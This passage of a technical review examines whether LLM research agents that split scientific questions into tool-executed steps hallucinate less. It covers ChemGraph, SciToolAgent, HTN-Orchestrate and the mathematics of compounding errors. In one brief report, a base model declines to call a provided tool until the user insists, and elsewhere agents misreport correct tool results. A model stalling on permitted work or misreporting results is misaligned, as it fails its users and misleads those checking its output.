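# LLM research agents that split scientific questions into tool-executed steps, and whether this limits hallucination

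## What are these research agents, and what counts as a hallucination?

An LLM research agent is a computer system in which a large language model works on a scientific question by calling other software, such as databases, simulators and literature search engines. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what comes next. Some of that text is fluent but false, which the field calls hallucination. Research groups in chemistry, biology, materials science and other fields have built such agents. The designers often argue that their agents hallucinate less than a plain chatbot because they break a question into smaller tasks and send each one to a program made for it.

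A small case from chemistry shows the problem they have in mind. Chemists can write a molecule as a SMILES string, a text code in which letters stand for atoms, brackets mark branches and digits mark where a ring closes. Acetic acid, for instance, is `CC(=O)O`. Pham, Tanikanti and Keçeli (2025), in *ChemGraph*, a set of slides from Argonne National Laboratory, show a request to OpenAI's model GPT-4o for the SMILES string of 9-[(2,6-dichlorophenyl)methyl]-N-(furan-2-ylmethyl)purin-6-amine. GPT-4o began well. It listed the parts of the name correctly, including the single amino group at position 6 of the purine core. Then it wrote this:

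`Clc1cccc(Cl)c1CN2c3nc(nc(NCC4=CC=CO4)c3nc2)N`

This SMILES string describes a different molecule from the one named, although it looks like any other SMILES string. The final N is a second amino group, attached to a carbon that has no substituent in the named molecule.

The slides show this next to the answer from ChemGraph, the group's own agent, running on the smaller model GPT-4o-mini. The model requested a call to the function `molecule_name_to_smiles`, with the chemical name as input, rather than composing a SMILES string itself. The function returned the correct string, and the model copied it into its answer.

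That is one molecule, presumably picked to make the point, and the two runs differ in the model as well as the tool. ChemGraph was probably at a disadvantage, since GPT-4o-mini is the weaker model. Larger tests suggest that the failure is common. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5 the systematic names of 9,201 molecules, with no tools and at a low reasoning setting, and got the correct SMILES string 43.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 71.0% when they asked for the same molecules in their own format, which simply lists atoms and bonds. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in writing the string rather than reading the name, which fits what GPT-4o did above. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, tested ten models on common names instead of systematic ones and found accuracies between 29.4% and 56.6%. They put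 human experts, search engines and professional software near 100% on the same task. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, Runcie and colleagues used a conventional name-parsing program, OPSIN, to turn names into structures when scoring their experiment.

### How a model calls a tool

The language model inside an agent is its base model. It takes in text and puts out text, so it can't run other software itself. The scaffold is ordinary code that surrounds the model, keeps the conversation history and connects the model to other software. It gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each tool and the inputs it needs. When the model's output contains a tool call (a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs), the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the history and runs the model again on the updated history.

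ChemGraph has six tools in its published tests. Besides the name converter, they include a calculator and functions that turn a SMILES string into three-dimensional coordinates and run physical simulations. In *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025) treat close integration with specialised tools as a defining trait of scientific agents, and they also count laboratory hardware as a tool. Coscientist, a chemistry agent from 2023, had four commands for searching the web, running Python code, looking up documentation and carrying out an experiment, according to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* by Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025).

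An agent that has a tool does not always use it. When Pham and colleagues tested ChemGraph on 30 name conversions, one of their base models, Claude-3.5-haiku, sometimes wrote the SMILES string itself or declined to call the converter. In one case, it gave the reason that a systematic name might not work as input, but made the call after the user insisted. So even when readers know which tools an agent had, they need to check the record of the run to find out what produced its answer.

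Many of these agents follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced. The name joins "reason" and "act". At step $t$ the model has in front of it a context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each $a$ is an action the model took and each $o$ is an observation, meaning whatever came back from outside. The model produces the next action from that context. What Yao and colleagues added was a second sort of action. They enlarged the set of possible actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language, so that the model can also write a "thought". A thought changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. It does stay in the context, so it affects everything the model writes afterwards. A typical thought splits up the question ("I need to search x, find y, then find z") or notes that a page did not contain the fact in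 question.

Their question-answering agent could search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a string within the page, or finish with an answer. It repeated a cycle of thought, action and observation until the model gave an answer or reached a limit of seven steps on one dataset and five on another. The researchers put three or six hand-written examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, and it continued in the same format without retraining. The full record of such a run, with its thoughts, tool calls, results and conclusions, is called a trajectory.

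This pattern is still in use. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes its agent as a cycle of thought, action and observation that ends when the agent takes a finishing action or reaches an iteration limit. Ren and colleagues cite dozens of scientific agents whose prompts prescribe a similar response format.

### From a lone model to a team of agents

In the SMILES example, GPT-4o answered directly from memory, so every fact in its answer had to come from its training or from the wording of the question.

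A single agent with tools runs one base model in one loop with one growing context. If a user asks ChemGraph for the Gibbs free energy of a named molecule at a given temperature, the model calls the name converter, then the coordinate function, then the simulation, and reads each result before making the next call.

Then there are systems in which a controlling agent splits the question and passes the parts to sub-agents. (Papers also call the controlling agent a supervisor, orchestrator or planner.) A sub-agent is a separate instance of a model with its own instructions and its own context. Pham and colleagues built such a version of ChemGraph for questions about whole reactions, which take 9 to 12 tool calls. Take the enthalpy change of a reaction A + B → C, the heat that the reaction absorbs or gives off. It needs three separate calculations and one subtraction:

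$$\Delta H = H_C - H_A - H_B.$$

In ChemGraph, a planner writes one task for each substance. Executors with the same tools as the single agent carry out the tasks one after another, and each returns a summary. An aggregator then works out the final figure from the original question, the plan and the summaries. The planner and aggregator are separate model instances that share the controlling agent's job, which other systems give to one instance.

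Hallucination is particularly a concern when an executor's result is summarized for the next agent and when a model combines the results into a conclusion. At both steps, a language model can write something that the tool outputs do not contain. In ChemGraph, for example, the aggregator never sees the atomic coordinates or the vibrational frequencies, only what the executor wrote about them. Some systems add a verifier to catch such errors. In the general scheme that Ren and colleagues draw from the literature, the planner splits the task, tools carry out the parts, a verifier checks the intermediate results, and the planner revises the plan if something fails the check.

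### Decomposition and tool use are separate ingredients

A controlling agent with sub-agents differs from a model that answers from memory in at least two ways. It can use tools, and it uses decomposition, which means splitting a question into smaller tasks that can be carried out and checked separately. A system can easily have one without the other.

The SMILES example uses a tool but involves practically no decomposition, since one question leads to one call and one answer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested the reverse, a design with decomposition but no specialised program to carry out the steps. A planner split a general-knowledge question into ordered steps, further language-model calls worked through them and passed their text along, and an aggregator wrote the answer.

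Most papers on research agents introduce task-splitting and tools together, then credit the whole design when the agent makes fewer errors than a bare model. This is the main difficulty in judging whether splitting the work reduces hallucination. If a bare model gets a molecule wrong and a team of five agents with a name converter gets it right, the converter may explain the whole improvement, and a single agent with the same converter might have done just as well.

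Tran and Kiela point out that multi-agent systems usually generate more reasoning text before they answer, so an apparent benefit of using several agents may come from the extra computation. A fair test of decomposition would hold the model, the tools and the amount of reasoning fixed and vary only how the work is divided.

Some studies partly separate the effect of dividing up the work from the effect of using tools. ChemGraph's executors have the same tools as its single agent, so comparing the two versions isolates the division of labour better than most comparisons do, though it does not equalise the amount of text. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) also uses identical tool interfaces for every arrangement of agents. Yao and colleagues varied tool access instead. One of their baselines, chain-of-thought prompting, keeps the written step-by-step reasoning but removes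 the actions and observations, so the main thing it lacks is access to Wikipedia. An experiment like this, which removes or replaces one part of a system to see what that part contributes, is called an ablation.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" in several ways. An older distinction comes from tasks such as summarising, where the model works from a given text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts that text, and an extrinsic one adds something that the text can neither support nor refute. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an intrinsic example in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary states that the regulator rejected it. Its extrinsic example, "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885," describes an animal that never existed.

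More recent work often distinguishes hallucination from factual error. Judging whether a statement is true requires some authority outside the model, but its faithfulness can be judged against the evidence the model was supposed to use. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses "hallucination" only for statements that are unfaithful to that evidence. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) also separates the two, and it does not count an answer as a hallucination if it has become outdated because the world changed.

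This narrow usage makes benchmarks easier to build, but people who rely on an agent's report need its statements to be true as well as faithful. A more useful, broader definition for research is that a hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or that the evidence available to the agent does not support. GPT-4o's SMILES string counts because it is false. The definition also covers fabrication, which is a claim that nothing the agent retrieved or computed supports, such as a binding energy reported after the simulation crashed. It covers misattribution too, which is a claim attached to a source that does not support it, such as a compound's correct melting point cited to a paper about a different compound.

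Under this definition, a true statement can be a hallucination. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text given to the model lists 2001 as Google's founding year, and the model answers 1998, which is correct. This is a problem if a research agent presents 1998 as the date in its document, because a reader who checks the document will not find it there, and nothing in the trajectory distinguishes the correct recall from an invention. An agent that gave the document's date and flagged it as doubtful would avoid the problem.

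A statement can also be faithful to its source and still be false. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania and put out two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, by that April Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. The chatbots repeated the fake literature's claims but were not fully faithful to it, because at least one of the preprints stated outright that the whole paper was made up. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recounts that a peer-reviewed journal article later cited bixonimania as an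 emerging condition. An agent that reported and cited this article accurately would be fully faithful to its source, but its user would still believe in a disease that does not exist.

A wrong answer is not always a hallucination. Yao and colleagues hand-labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs each from ReAct and chain-of-thought prompting, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. They found no hallucinations among ReAct's failures. In 47% the reasoning went wrong, often because the model got stuck repeating itself. In 23% the search returned nothing useful, and in 29% the answer was right but did not match the official wording. Among the chain-of-thought failures, 56% were hallucinations. Yet on the full question set, ReAct answered slightly fewer questions correctly (27.4%) than chain-of-thought prompting (29.4%).

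Hallucinated facts or reasoning also lay behind 6% of ReAct's correct answers and 14% of those from chain-of-thought prompting. These are small samples from a 2022 model, but they show why a score for final answers is a poor measure of hallucination. Such a score would have ranked chain-of-thought prompting slightly above ReAct, even though it made up more facts.

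## How does a controlling agent split a question and send each part to a tool?

A user might ask an agent, "Which known inhibitor of protein X has the lowest molecular weight, and has it been tested in humans?" An inhibitor is a compound that blocks a protein's activity. A single source is unlikely to hold the whole answer. A compound database lists inhibitors, a small chemistry program calculates molecular weights, and a trial registry records which compounds researchers have given to people. The fictional run below, with invented compounds and numbers, shows how an agent with these three tools might answer.

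### One run, step by step

The base model first writes a plan: find the inhibitors, calculate their weights and pick the lightest, search the registry for that compound, and write the answer. The agent has to compare the weights before it searches the registry, because until then it doesn't know which compound to look up.

The model then chooses a tool for the first task by comparing the task with the tool descriptions in its context. This is easy with three tools but harder with hundreds, because many descriptions look alike and they fill the context.

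Next, the model fills in the tool's inputs. The database needs an identifier for the protein and a definition of "inhibitor", which the question doesn't give. Compound databases commonly record an IC50, the concentration of a compound that halves the protein's activity, so the model has to pick a maximum IC50. Suppose it picks 1,000 nanomolar. A maximum of 10,000 nanomolar would also include weaker compounds, and one of them might be lighter than anything on the stricter list.

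*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that checks every tool call and runs only the valid ones. It returns each result with one of four statuses: OK, parse error, execution error or timeout. The model can use an error status to correct the format, change the inputs or switch tools.

Here is the whole run, up to the final answer:

| Step | What the model writes | What the tool returns |
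|---|---|---|
| Plan | Find inhibitors, compare weights, check trials for the lightest | (no tool runs) |
| Compound database | Protein X, IC50 below 1,000 nM | X-7, X-12 and X-40, with a SMILES string for each |
| Mass calculation | The three SMILES strings, copied from the database output | 371.4, 412.5, 298.3 |
| Trial registry | X-40 | No matching trials |
| Compound database | Other names for X-40 | AB-40 |
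| Trial registry | AB-40 | One completed phase 1 trial |

After each result, the model has to read the output and either accept it or change the plan. A scaffold like the one above would have marked the first registry search OK, because the search ran properly and found nothing. The model could have accepted that result and answered that nobody had tested X-40 in humans. Instead, it added a task to the original plan because the trial's sponsor might have registered the compound under another name.

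Finally, the model combines the results. Bold marks the words that came from a tool:

> The lightest known inhibitor of protein X is **X-40**, with a molecular weight of **298.3**. A **phase 1** trial has tested it in humans, under the name **AB-40**.

The model supplied everything else. It produced "lightest" by comparing three numbers itself, although it could have called a sorting program. The word "known" leaves out the cut-off of 1,000 nanomolar, so a reader of this answer would not learn about it. The model also copied the bold words from its context.

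In some systems, the right-hand column would also contain text written by a language model. Yuan and colleagues trained a controlling agent, ParaManager, that calls sub-agents in the same format it uses for a search engine or a code interpreter. In *OrchMAS* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the controlling model's "tool calls" go to another language model, which is told to act as, say, a researcher or a maths solver. A call to the "researcher" returns what that model wrote without consulting a database. A fact returned by a "tool call" may therefore still have come from a language model.

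### Splits that people write in advance

The simplest way to organise such a run is a fixed pipeline, in which the designers choose the steps and their order. For the inhibitor question, they would connect the database to the mass calculator and the calculator to the registry. Each step passes its output to the next in a set format, such as a list of names and SMILES strings. A language model may still fill in the inputs and write the answer, but it doesn't choose the steps.

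A fixed pipeline is predictable, but the one just described would have stopped at the empty registry result because it has no stage for looking up other names. Feng and colleagues similarly criticize hand-built pipelines because early mistakes often carry through to later stages, and the system can't add a check or skip a step in response to intermediate results.

A more flexible version replaces the single sequence with a set of rules. In *HTN Planning as a Coordination Layer for Multi-Server MCP Tool Orchestration* (2026), each rule is a Python function that breaks one type of task into an ordered list of subtasks. A conventional planning program builds the plan from these rules, without a language model. The same request always produces the same plan, and people can verify it before anything runs. However, someone must first write a rule for each type of task, which is hard to do for open-ended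 research questions.

### SciToolAgent: a planner paired with an executor

In many research agents, a language model writes the plan. In the planner–executor design, a separate executor carries it out, as in the version of ChemGraph for whole reactions. The planner sends the executor a list of tasks or tools and gets back results or summaries.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Zhejiang University built *SciToolAgent*, which applies this design to more than 500 tools from biology, chemistry and materials science. Its planner uses a graph that the group made by hand. The graph records what each tool does, its input and output formats, and how risky it is. It also records which tools can follow one another because one tool's output fits another's input.

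The planner uses the graph to narrow down the tools before the language model sees them:

1. It compares the question $q$ with the description of every tool $T_i$ and keeps the five most similar. The similarity score $S(q, T_i)$ is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
2. Around each of those five, it looks at the tools up to three links away in the graph. It joins the description of each neighbour $T_j$ to that of $T_i$, compares the joined text with the question, and keeps the five best neighbours.
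3. It ranks the resulting candidates by the product $S(q, T_i) \times S(q, T_i \oplus T_j)$, where $\oplus$ means joining the descriptions, and keeps the top ten.
4. The language model arranges tools from this shortlist into a chain $T_1 \rightarrow T_2 \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow T_m$.

The neighbour search is meant to find tools that the question doesn't mention. In one SciToolAgent case study, a user wanted porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks that were stable above 400 °C, absorbed plenty of carbon dioxide and cost less than ¥100. The user supplied structure files, but the price tool accepted only CAS numbers, which are catalogue numbers for chemicals. SciToolAgent's chain included two conversions that the request hadn't mentioned, from the files to SMILES strings and from those strings to CAS numbers, before looking up the prices.

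The executor runs the tools in the chain in order. For each tool, a language model extracts the inputs from the question and the context, and if the tool returns an error, the executor adjusts the inputs and tries again. Outputs from high-risk tools are also checked against a database of hazardous compounds and toxic proteins. A third component, the summarizer, then combines the outputs, looks for conflicts between them and checks whether they answer the question. If they don't, it requests a new chain from the planner.

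SciToolAgent therefore plans the whole chain before running any tool. In the inhibitor example, it would pass the empty registry result to the summarizer and search for another name only if the summarizer rated the result unsatisfactory.

Ding and colleagues tested the agent on SciToolEval, a set of 531 questions they created for the purpose, of which 152 need one tool and 379 need several. GPT-4o wrote the questions from descriptions of the tools. A ReAct agent, also running on GPT-4o, then produced the reference answers, with access to only the relevant tools. Three experts reviewed the questions, the tool use and the answers. GPT-4o also graded each agent by comparing its chain of tools and final answer with the references.

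SciToolAgent reached an overall accuracy of 94%, about 10 points above the best competing agents. On questions that need several tools, it beat ReAct by about 20 points and Reflexion by about 10. Reflexion adds a step where the model reviews its failed attempts.

ReAct's trouble in the test was probably in finding the right tools among hundreds, since it was good enough to draft the reference answers when given only those tools. The graph makes that search easier, which helps to explain the gap. The test is weaker evidence of how agents handle working scientists' questions, because the group wrote the questions to fit the tools. It also doesn't measure hallucination. Ding and colleagues mention that Reflexion hallucinated in two of their four case studies, but don't give a rate for any agent.

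A later paper from the same university shows how much SciToolAgent depends on its graph. In *SciToolAgent-Evo*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) left half of the tools out of the graph and gave the agents only minimal descriptions of them. Every agent had the same split of tools, executor and summarizer, so only the planning differed. On SciToolEval, SciToolAgent answered 51.2% of questions correctly with GPT-5.4-mini as the base model and 60.7% with Gemini-3-flash, while ReAct scored 73.6% and 75.1%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the original 94%, because the base models and the grader had changed, but the ranking of the two agents had reversed. Tang and colleagues also present a successor to SciToolAgent in the paper, which scored 82.8% and 78.0%.

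SciToolAgent did keep the advantage of using fewer tokens (word fragments). On a second benchmark, it used about 7,300 per question, compared with about 72,500 for ReAct, which rereads its growing history at every step.

That second benchmark also shows that long chains are hard to plan. The successor system, running on GPT-5.4-mini, correctly answered 83.5% of questions that needed one or two tools, but only 32.9% of those that needed five to ten. Its accuracy in choosing tools fell by a similar amount, from 85.7% to 36.8%. Most of the additional errors therefore seem to come from bad plans rather than misread outputs.

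### HTN-Orchestrate: a tree of tasks that grows during the run

An agent can also leave part of the plan open until it has some results. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that does this. HTN stands for hierarchical task network, an idea from 1970s planning research. Classical HTN planners split tasks using a library of rules, but in this system a language model writes the splits during the run.

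The plan is a network $\mathcal{T} = (V, E_h, E_d)$. $V$ is the set of tasks, with the user's question at the top. Links in $E_h$ connect each task to the smaller tasks, or children, it splits into. Links in $E_d$ connect children of the same parent when one depends on another's result. The inhibitor question might have three children: find the inhibitors, identify the lightest, and check whether anyone has tested it in humans. The second and third would each depend on the one before.

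A task $v$ becomes ready under this condition:

$$\text{Ready}(v) \iff v \text{ has no children, } v \text{ is pending, and every prerequisite of } v \text{ is complete.}$$

The system then works as follows:

1. For each ready task that still needs planning, the planner reads the original question, the task, the tasks above it and summaries of the prerequisite results. It either marks the task for direct execution or splits it into at most four children. Its instructions tell it to split only when there are at least two distinct lines of work that would benefit from separate execution.
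2. The scaffold checks each proposed split for coverage and for circular dependencies. If either check fails, the planner revises the split.
3. When no more ready tasks need planning, the system runs all the tasks that are ready for execution in parallel. It then returns to the planner with the results.
4. Once all the children of a task have finished, a model combines their results into a result for the parent. This continues up the tree to the original question.
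5. If the tree fails to produce an answer, the planner can build a new one, once. It starts from the evidence gathered so far, and each fact it keeps needs a supporting quotation and a source.

A plan fails the coverage check if it leaves out part of the question, for example by finding the lightest inhibitor but never looking for trials. It fails the circularity check if two tasks each need the other's result, since neither could start. Ordinary code can detect circularity, but coverage is harder to guarantee because it depends on what the task descriptions mean.

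The planner passes each task marked for execution to a separate orchestrator rather than calling the search engine itself. The orchestrator is a model instance that can send out workers, wait for their reports or finish. Workers are ReAct agents that either research a point or verify a proposed answer, and up to three can work on a task at once. The orchestrator receives the original question, its own task, descriptions of the relevant tasks above it and summaries of prerequisite results, each limited to 6,000 characters. Workers return their findings with evidence, a confidence score and a list of which requirements the evidence supports, contradicts or leaves open. The orchestrator then returns its result to the planner as a summary.

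A task can count as complete even if its question is still open. The tasks that depend on it then use whatever partial findings it produced, and the result is labeled unresolved.

One test question was to find the year a radio station first broadcast, starting from clues about a 1993 supplement to a role-playing game. HTN-Orchestrate found the supplement's four authors before planning the next task, which was to check which of them had written a children's book in 2015. A version that planned everything in advance had to search for children's authors with role-playing credits, then compare that list with the supplement's authors. Both got the right answer, 1980, but HTN-Orchestrate used 15 workers and the other version used 20.

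Deng and colleagues compared the system with three others, all on the same base model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. ReAct and DeepSeek Harness are single agents. Agent Team has a main agent that sends tasks to sub-agents in parallel, but it keeps no task tree. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | ReAct | DeepSeek Harness | Agent Team | HTN-Orchestrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 73.9 | 80.3 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
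| FrontierScience-Research | 25.0 | 31.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 74.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| SUPERChem (chemistry) | 65.2 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 73.4 |
| PRL-Bench (physics research) | 36.1 | 39.9 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

HTN-Orchestrate came first on all five benchmarks. For the four science benchmarks, the group switched off search and page retrieval but let the agents run Python. Those gains therefore come from dividing up reasoning and calculation, not from sending parts of a question to scientific databases. The agents could search on BrowseComp, but its questions are general puzzles about hard-to-find facts. The benchmarks score final answers or written solutions, and none measures hallucinations.

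The group then tested the system on 200 BrowseComp questions, removing one part at a time. The full system answered 184 correctly, and a version that planned the whole tree in advance answered 181. The full system got eight questions right that the other version missed, and missed five that the other version got right. This difference could easily be chance, especially as each version ran only once, so the evidence that waiting for results before planning further makes answers more accurate is weak. Waiting may save time, since the median run took 25 minutes with the full system and 30 with the tree planned in advance.

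When a single ReAct agent replaced the team of workers on each task, the system answered 179 of 200 questions correctly, using about 6 workers per question instead of 23. Plain ReAct, which has no tree, answered 158 of the same questions correctly. So most of the improvement over plain ReAct remained when the system kept the tree but gave each task to one agent. This supports splitting the work, although the reduced version could still run several agents and start again with a new plan, so it probably also did more computation than plain ReAct.

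### Parallel agents with a shared record

In a task tree, each task passes its results to the tasks the planner has linked it to. Agents can instead work in parallel and write their findings to a shared record that later tasks can use. Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) runs up to ten literature and data-analysis tasks per cycle, adds summaries of the results to its record and uses the record to propose the next tasks.

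For the inhibitor question, one agent could search recent papers for compounds missing from the database while another looked for trials of X-40. If the first agent found a lighter compound, it would add that compound to the record, and the next cycle could include a search for its trials without anyone having planned that step.

Agents here usually pass on a summary rather than the raw output. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a benefit of using several agents, because each one works in a clean context and the lead agent reads short findings instead of pages of search results. But as with ChemGraph's aggregator, the lead agent misses whatever the summaries leave out unless it goes back to the original output.

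### What the base model still decides

A language model splits the question in every design above except the fixed pipeline and the rule-based planner. SciToolAgent's graph limits which tools the model can choose, but the model arranges them into a chain. In HTN-Orchestrate, the model writes the plan and, if the checks reject it, writes a replacement.

Even when people write the split, a model still makes the other choices, unless the designers replace those steps with ordinary code too. The model fills in the inputs, including any that the question leaves vague, such as the cut-off for what counts as an inhibitor. It then reads the outputs and judges whether they are good enough to continue. In SciToolAgent the summarizer makes that judgement, and in HTN-Orchestrate the orchestrators mostly do.

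The model that writes the final answer need not be the one that planned the work. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, ParaManager decides when to stop, and a separate model then writes the answer from the history of the run. That model has called no tools, so it relies entirely on the history.

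## Why should splitting the work reduce hallucination, and when does the argument hold?

The claim that splitting the work reduces hallucination combines five arguments. The agent looks facts up instead of recalling them, and it runs code instead of doing arithmetic in text. Each model call processes less text. The system can check results along the way and keep each statement linked to its source. Lookup and code need only tools, so a single agent can use them too. Smaller contexts and step-by-step checks depend more on how the system divides the work.

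### Lookup and code

The argument for lookup has the firmest theory behind it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. The catalogue number of a chemical is one example. They proved that a pretrained model must get some of these wrong if it is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things are true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) ties the error rate to the singleton rate $sr$, roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data:

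$$\text{err} \geq sr - (\text{small corrections}) - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. If a fifth of the catalogue numbers appear only once, a calibrated model will get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Later training can reduce this, for example by teaching the model to say that it doesn't know.

Research questions are full of rare facts like these. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat et al., 2025) proves that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can memorize, but not how many it can look up in an outside store. Lookup helps only if the store holds the right entry and the model asks for it and copies the result correctly.

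*T1* (2025) makes a similar argument for arithmetic. A near-optimal learner that checks from memory whether $a + b = c$ must store an amount of information that grows at least as fast as $M^3$, where $M$ sets the range of the numbers, but it needs to store none if it can use a calculator. This result probably overstates the problem, because the proof treats addition as a table to memorize and a model could learn the rule instead. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about systematic facts such as arithmetic.

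The practical reason to use code is that a program does a calculation the same way every time. But the model still has to specify the right calculation. If it writes code that subtracts a reaction's enthalpies in the wrong order, the program will return a precise number with the wrong sign.

A correct number can also come with a poor explanation. Megagon describes a study accepted to the ACL 2026 conference in which tools raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but models without tools won side-by-side comparisons of the reasoning up to 41.5% more often. If a research agent gives an unsupported explanation, that is a hallucination even if the number beside it is right.

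### Smaller contexts

Models tend to make more mistakes as their input grows, so it should help to give each part to a separate sub-agent. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM*, tested this on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They cut each input into chunks, gave every chunk to a worker and had a manager combine the answers. They describe the share of the ideal score that such a system keeps as a product:

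$$\rho_{\text{system}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{aggregator}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}.$$

The first factor falls when the answer depends on connections between chunks, the second when the manager combines the answers badly, and the third when workers make mistakes. Shorter inputs should reduce the workers' mistakes, but a single model that reads everything avoids the losses from the first two factors.

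Chunking helped models from 2024 find the $k$th-smallest number in a long list, answer questions and summarize. It made little difference to looking up a value by its key. It did badly at identifying a character whose name the researchers had masked in a script, because the clues were spread across the whole text. Newer models probably handle long inputs better, so chunking may now help only on longer ones.

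The instructions to the workers matter too. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one half contains 3, 5 and 9 while the other contains 12, 14 and 20. If each worker returns the second-smallest number in its half, the manager gets only 5 and 14, which aren't enough to determine the answer. In Xu and colleagues' version of this task, the planner instead tells each worker to return its two smallest numbers.

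Splitting can also keep errors out of the main agent's context. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models an agent that needs $N$ findings, each wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. If the agent reads them all, its context is error-free with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With one layer of sub-agents, it reads only about $\sqrt{N}$ summaries. For 100 findings and a 2% error rate, the chance of an error-free context rises from 13% to 82%. This assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding, which seems optimistic.

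A drawback of splitting the work is that summaries lose information. An analysis by He of records from 600 deep-research runs found that when a search returned exactly one result, the agent's next turn used or mentioned it only 57% of the time. He treats this as an estimate of how much information each layer of agents passes on. The estimate is rough, since some results were presumably useless and the agents were reading search results rather than other agents' summaries. Still, lost findings can cause hallucinations. If a sub-agent's summary omits the only trial of a compound, the main agent may report that nobody has tested it.

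### Checks and links to sources

A chatbot that answers in one go leaves little to inspect except the answer. An agent that works in steps produces intermediate results, such as a SMILES string, a list of compounds or a calculated energy, and a checker can test each one before the next step uses it. This helps only if the error is visible at that point, the checker doesn't make the same error, and the system then corrects it.

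Linking statements to their sources lets a reader or another program find the false ones, but only if the links lead to the right place and the reader or program follows them. Links work less well for statements about absence, such as "no trials exist", because the most an agent can link to is a search that found nothing.

### How errors add up over a run

Suppose that a run has $n$ steps, that each fails independently with probability $p$, and that one failed step spoils the answer. The probability that the run fails is

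$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With ten steps that each fail 5% of the time, this is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If a checker catches and repairs a share $d$ of the errors, the probability becomes

$$1-(1-p(1-d))^n.$$

For $d = 0.8$, it falls to about 10%. The model still has to combine the results. If it fails to do this correctly 20% of the time, the whole run succeeds with probability $0.904 \times 0.8$, or about 72%.

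Splitting therefore improves accuracy only if

$$(1-p(1-d))^n(1-s) > A,$$

where $s$ is the failure rate of the synthesis step and $A$ is the accuracy of a direct answer. With these numbers, splitting helps if the model would otherwise be right less than 72% of the time. Without the checker, that threshold drops to 48%. Even perfect steps can't lift the run above 80%, because the synthesis step fails in a fifth of runs.

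A direct answer may involve several steps too, even if the model doesn't write them down. If the model had to complete the same ten steps on its own, with a 10% chance of error at each, $A$ would be only 35%. Splitting is most promising for questions like this and least promising for questions the model already answers well.

Hallucination can also fall without any gain in accuracy. Suppose the checker catches 80% of errors but can't repair them, so the agent stops without answering when an error is caught. Before synthesis, about 60% of ten-step runs would be correct, 34% would stop and 7% would continue with an undetected error. The agent would answer fewer questions and make fewer false statements than one whose checker could repair the errors it caught.

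Compounding errors may be only part of why agents fail. *Less Is More* (2026) compared ways for a chatbot to answer questions about source code. With the model Qwen 72B, a tool-using agent got 25.0% right and a simpler method got 58.3%. The agent took 4.8 steps on average. At 90% accuracy per step, compounding would predict a score of about 60%. Compounding alone would explain the 25% only if each step were about 75% accurate, but the agent also got stuck exploring and sometimes misreported correct tool results.

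He tested the same formula on hand-offs, using 1,012 multi-agent runs that other researchers had labelled for coordination failures. In the best fit, about 6% of instructions from one agent to another go off target. At that rate, a run with ten hand-offs has a 47% chance of at least one such failure. But only one of the five systems gave strong evidence that failures rise with the number of hand-offs. The 6% may also be too high, because runs that go wrong tend to produce extra hand-offs.

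The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. It reports that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly. If errors cluster in a few bad runs, more runs will be error-free than the formula predicts for the same average error rate.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

The 72% figure depends on a checker that catches 80% of the errors the model actually makes. That rate is harder to reach if the same model plans, executes and checks, because it may accept its own mistakes as correct.

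Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a formula for this. Let $p$ be the probability that a step is wrong, $q$ the probability that the checker would miss an error there, and $\varphi$ the correlation between the two. The probability of an undetected error is

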